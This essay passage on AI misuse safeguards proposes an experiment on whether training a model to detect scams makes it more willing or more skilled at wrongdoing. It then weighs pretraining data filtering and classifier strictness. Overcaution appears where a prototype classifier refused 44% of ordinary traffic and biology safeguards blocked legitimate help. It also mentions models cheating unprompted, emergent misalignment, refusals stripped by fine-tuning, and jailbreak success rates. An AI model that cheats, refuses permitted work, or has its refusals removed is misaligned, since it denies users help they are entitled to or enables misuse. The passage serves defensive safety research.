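The researchers would first check that the detector had become better at detection. Next they would measure each copy's willingness to do wrong by giving it requests it could refuse and ordinary tasks in which it could cheat unprompted. They would remove refusals only after that, using the same short fine-tuning for every copy, and then measure skill at wrongdoing. A detector that outputs only labels would first need its original output layer back.

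One way to measure skill is to have each copy write scam emails in a simulation and count how many volunteers believe them. The grader should not be a classifier trained on the same data, because the detector copy would have learned what that classifier flags. The base model should succeed sometimes but not nearly always, or there would be little room for a difference between the copies to appear.

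One copy of each kind would not be enough. Compliance with harmful requests typically varied by about 5 points across Cao and colleagues' three runs of the same fine-tuning, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 3 points. With three copies of each kind, the margin of error on the difference between the two kinds would be about 7 points. With ten copies of each, it would be just under 3 points, barely small enough to detect a decline like the 3.2-point one OpenAI measured in its larger model.

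| Detector copies, compared with copies trained on reviews | What it would mean | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled, no more willing | Detection training teaches the offence | Use label-only detectors and protect their weights as one would an attack tool |
| More willing, no more skilled | Detection training changes the model's inclinations | Keep the detector separate from the assistant, and repeat safety training before any release |
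| More skilled and more willing | Both problems are real | Do all of the above, and give the detector no tools |
| Neither, but better at detection | The training improved only recognition | Concentrate on protecting the training data and scores |
| No better at detection | The training failed | Improve it and run the test again |

All the copies, including those trained on reviews, might also become more willing than the base model. That would suggest that fine-tuning in general is the cause, and the remedy would be to repeat safety training after fine-tuning on any subject.

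A result of "neither" would apply only to scams and to models of about that size. Emergent misalignment is stronger in larger models, and a model trained to detect software flaws might learn more about attacking than one trained to detect scams. A university group could still fine-tune gpt-oss-20b on harmless labelling now and add the control that OpenAI's comparison lacked, though it would have to guess how much training OpenAI used.

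### Removing the knowledge from pretraining

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material, rather than containing what it already knows. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered ones and did as well on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted relearning it, even when trained on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Refusals are far more fragile, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them.

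But the filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best when the information is hard to find elsewhere.

Filtering training data also suits some kinds of wrongdoing much better than others. A filter can remove the identifiable documents that contain knowledge of a pathogen, but there is no similar set of documents to remove for scam emails, because any persuasive letter helps a model learn to write them. A developer also can't filter out the general coding ability that Anthropic credits for Mythos Preview's exploits and still have a model that is useful for programming.

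The filter is itself a detector. Suppose 100,000 of a billion documents are dangerous, and the filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It leaves in 5,000 dangerous documents and removes about 10 million harmless ones, many of which would probably be ordinary biology. To correct a mistake in the filter, developers have to pretrain the model again, whereas they can replace a safety classifier in days or weeks.

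The main drawback for detection is that a model trained on less text about a harm is worse at recognising it. Wang and colleagues designed SLUNG to avoid this trade-off, but they didn't test it on anything like weapons.

A company could instead pretrain its public assistant on filtered text and build a separate detector from a model trained on unfiltered text. The detector would then contain the dangerous knowledge, which is a strong reason to restrict its output to labels and keep it on the company's servers. A probe on the assistant might not work, because the filtered model may not represent the distinctions the probe needs to detect.

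### The cost of a weak detector

All these precautions could make detectors worse, and weak detectors carry risks too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on what safeguards its developers use and how they test them (Amodei, 2026).

In November 2026, his company acted on this. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

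Only the release pause was about classifiers. Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

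A company with a weak classifier could release its model anyway and make the classifier stricter, but this can block legitimate use. The 2025 prototype protected well but refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem with Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the model's blocks on biology by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring virology and toxicology. Before the change, biologists had presumably been losing a lot of legitimate help.

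The other option is to accept more misuse. In tests of the improved 2025 classifiers, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a chatbot that relied on its own refusals, compared with less than 5% when the classifiers guarded it. Given that difference, the possibility that a classifier learns some harmful skills from its training is a small concern, provided that it can output only labels and its weights stay secure. Leaving the most harmful examples out of its training data to prevent this would probably do more harm than good.

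How good a classifier needs to be depends on the offence. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which a weapons project takes several steps and the user has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, a figure based on their most successful tester. The chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The true protection is weaker, because real steps aren't independent and a determined user can try again. A scam email, by contrast, takes only one step, so a classifier that let through 60% of requests for one would hardly slow a scammer down.
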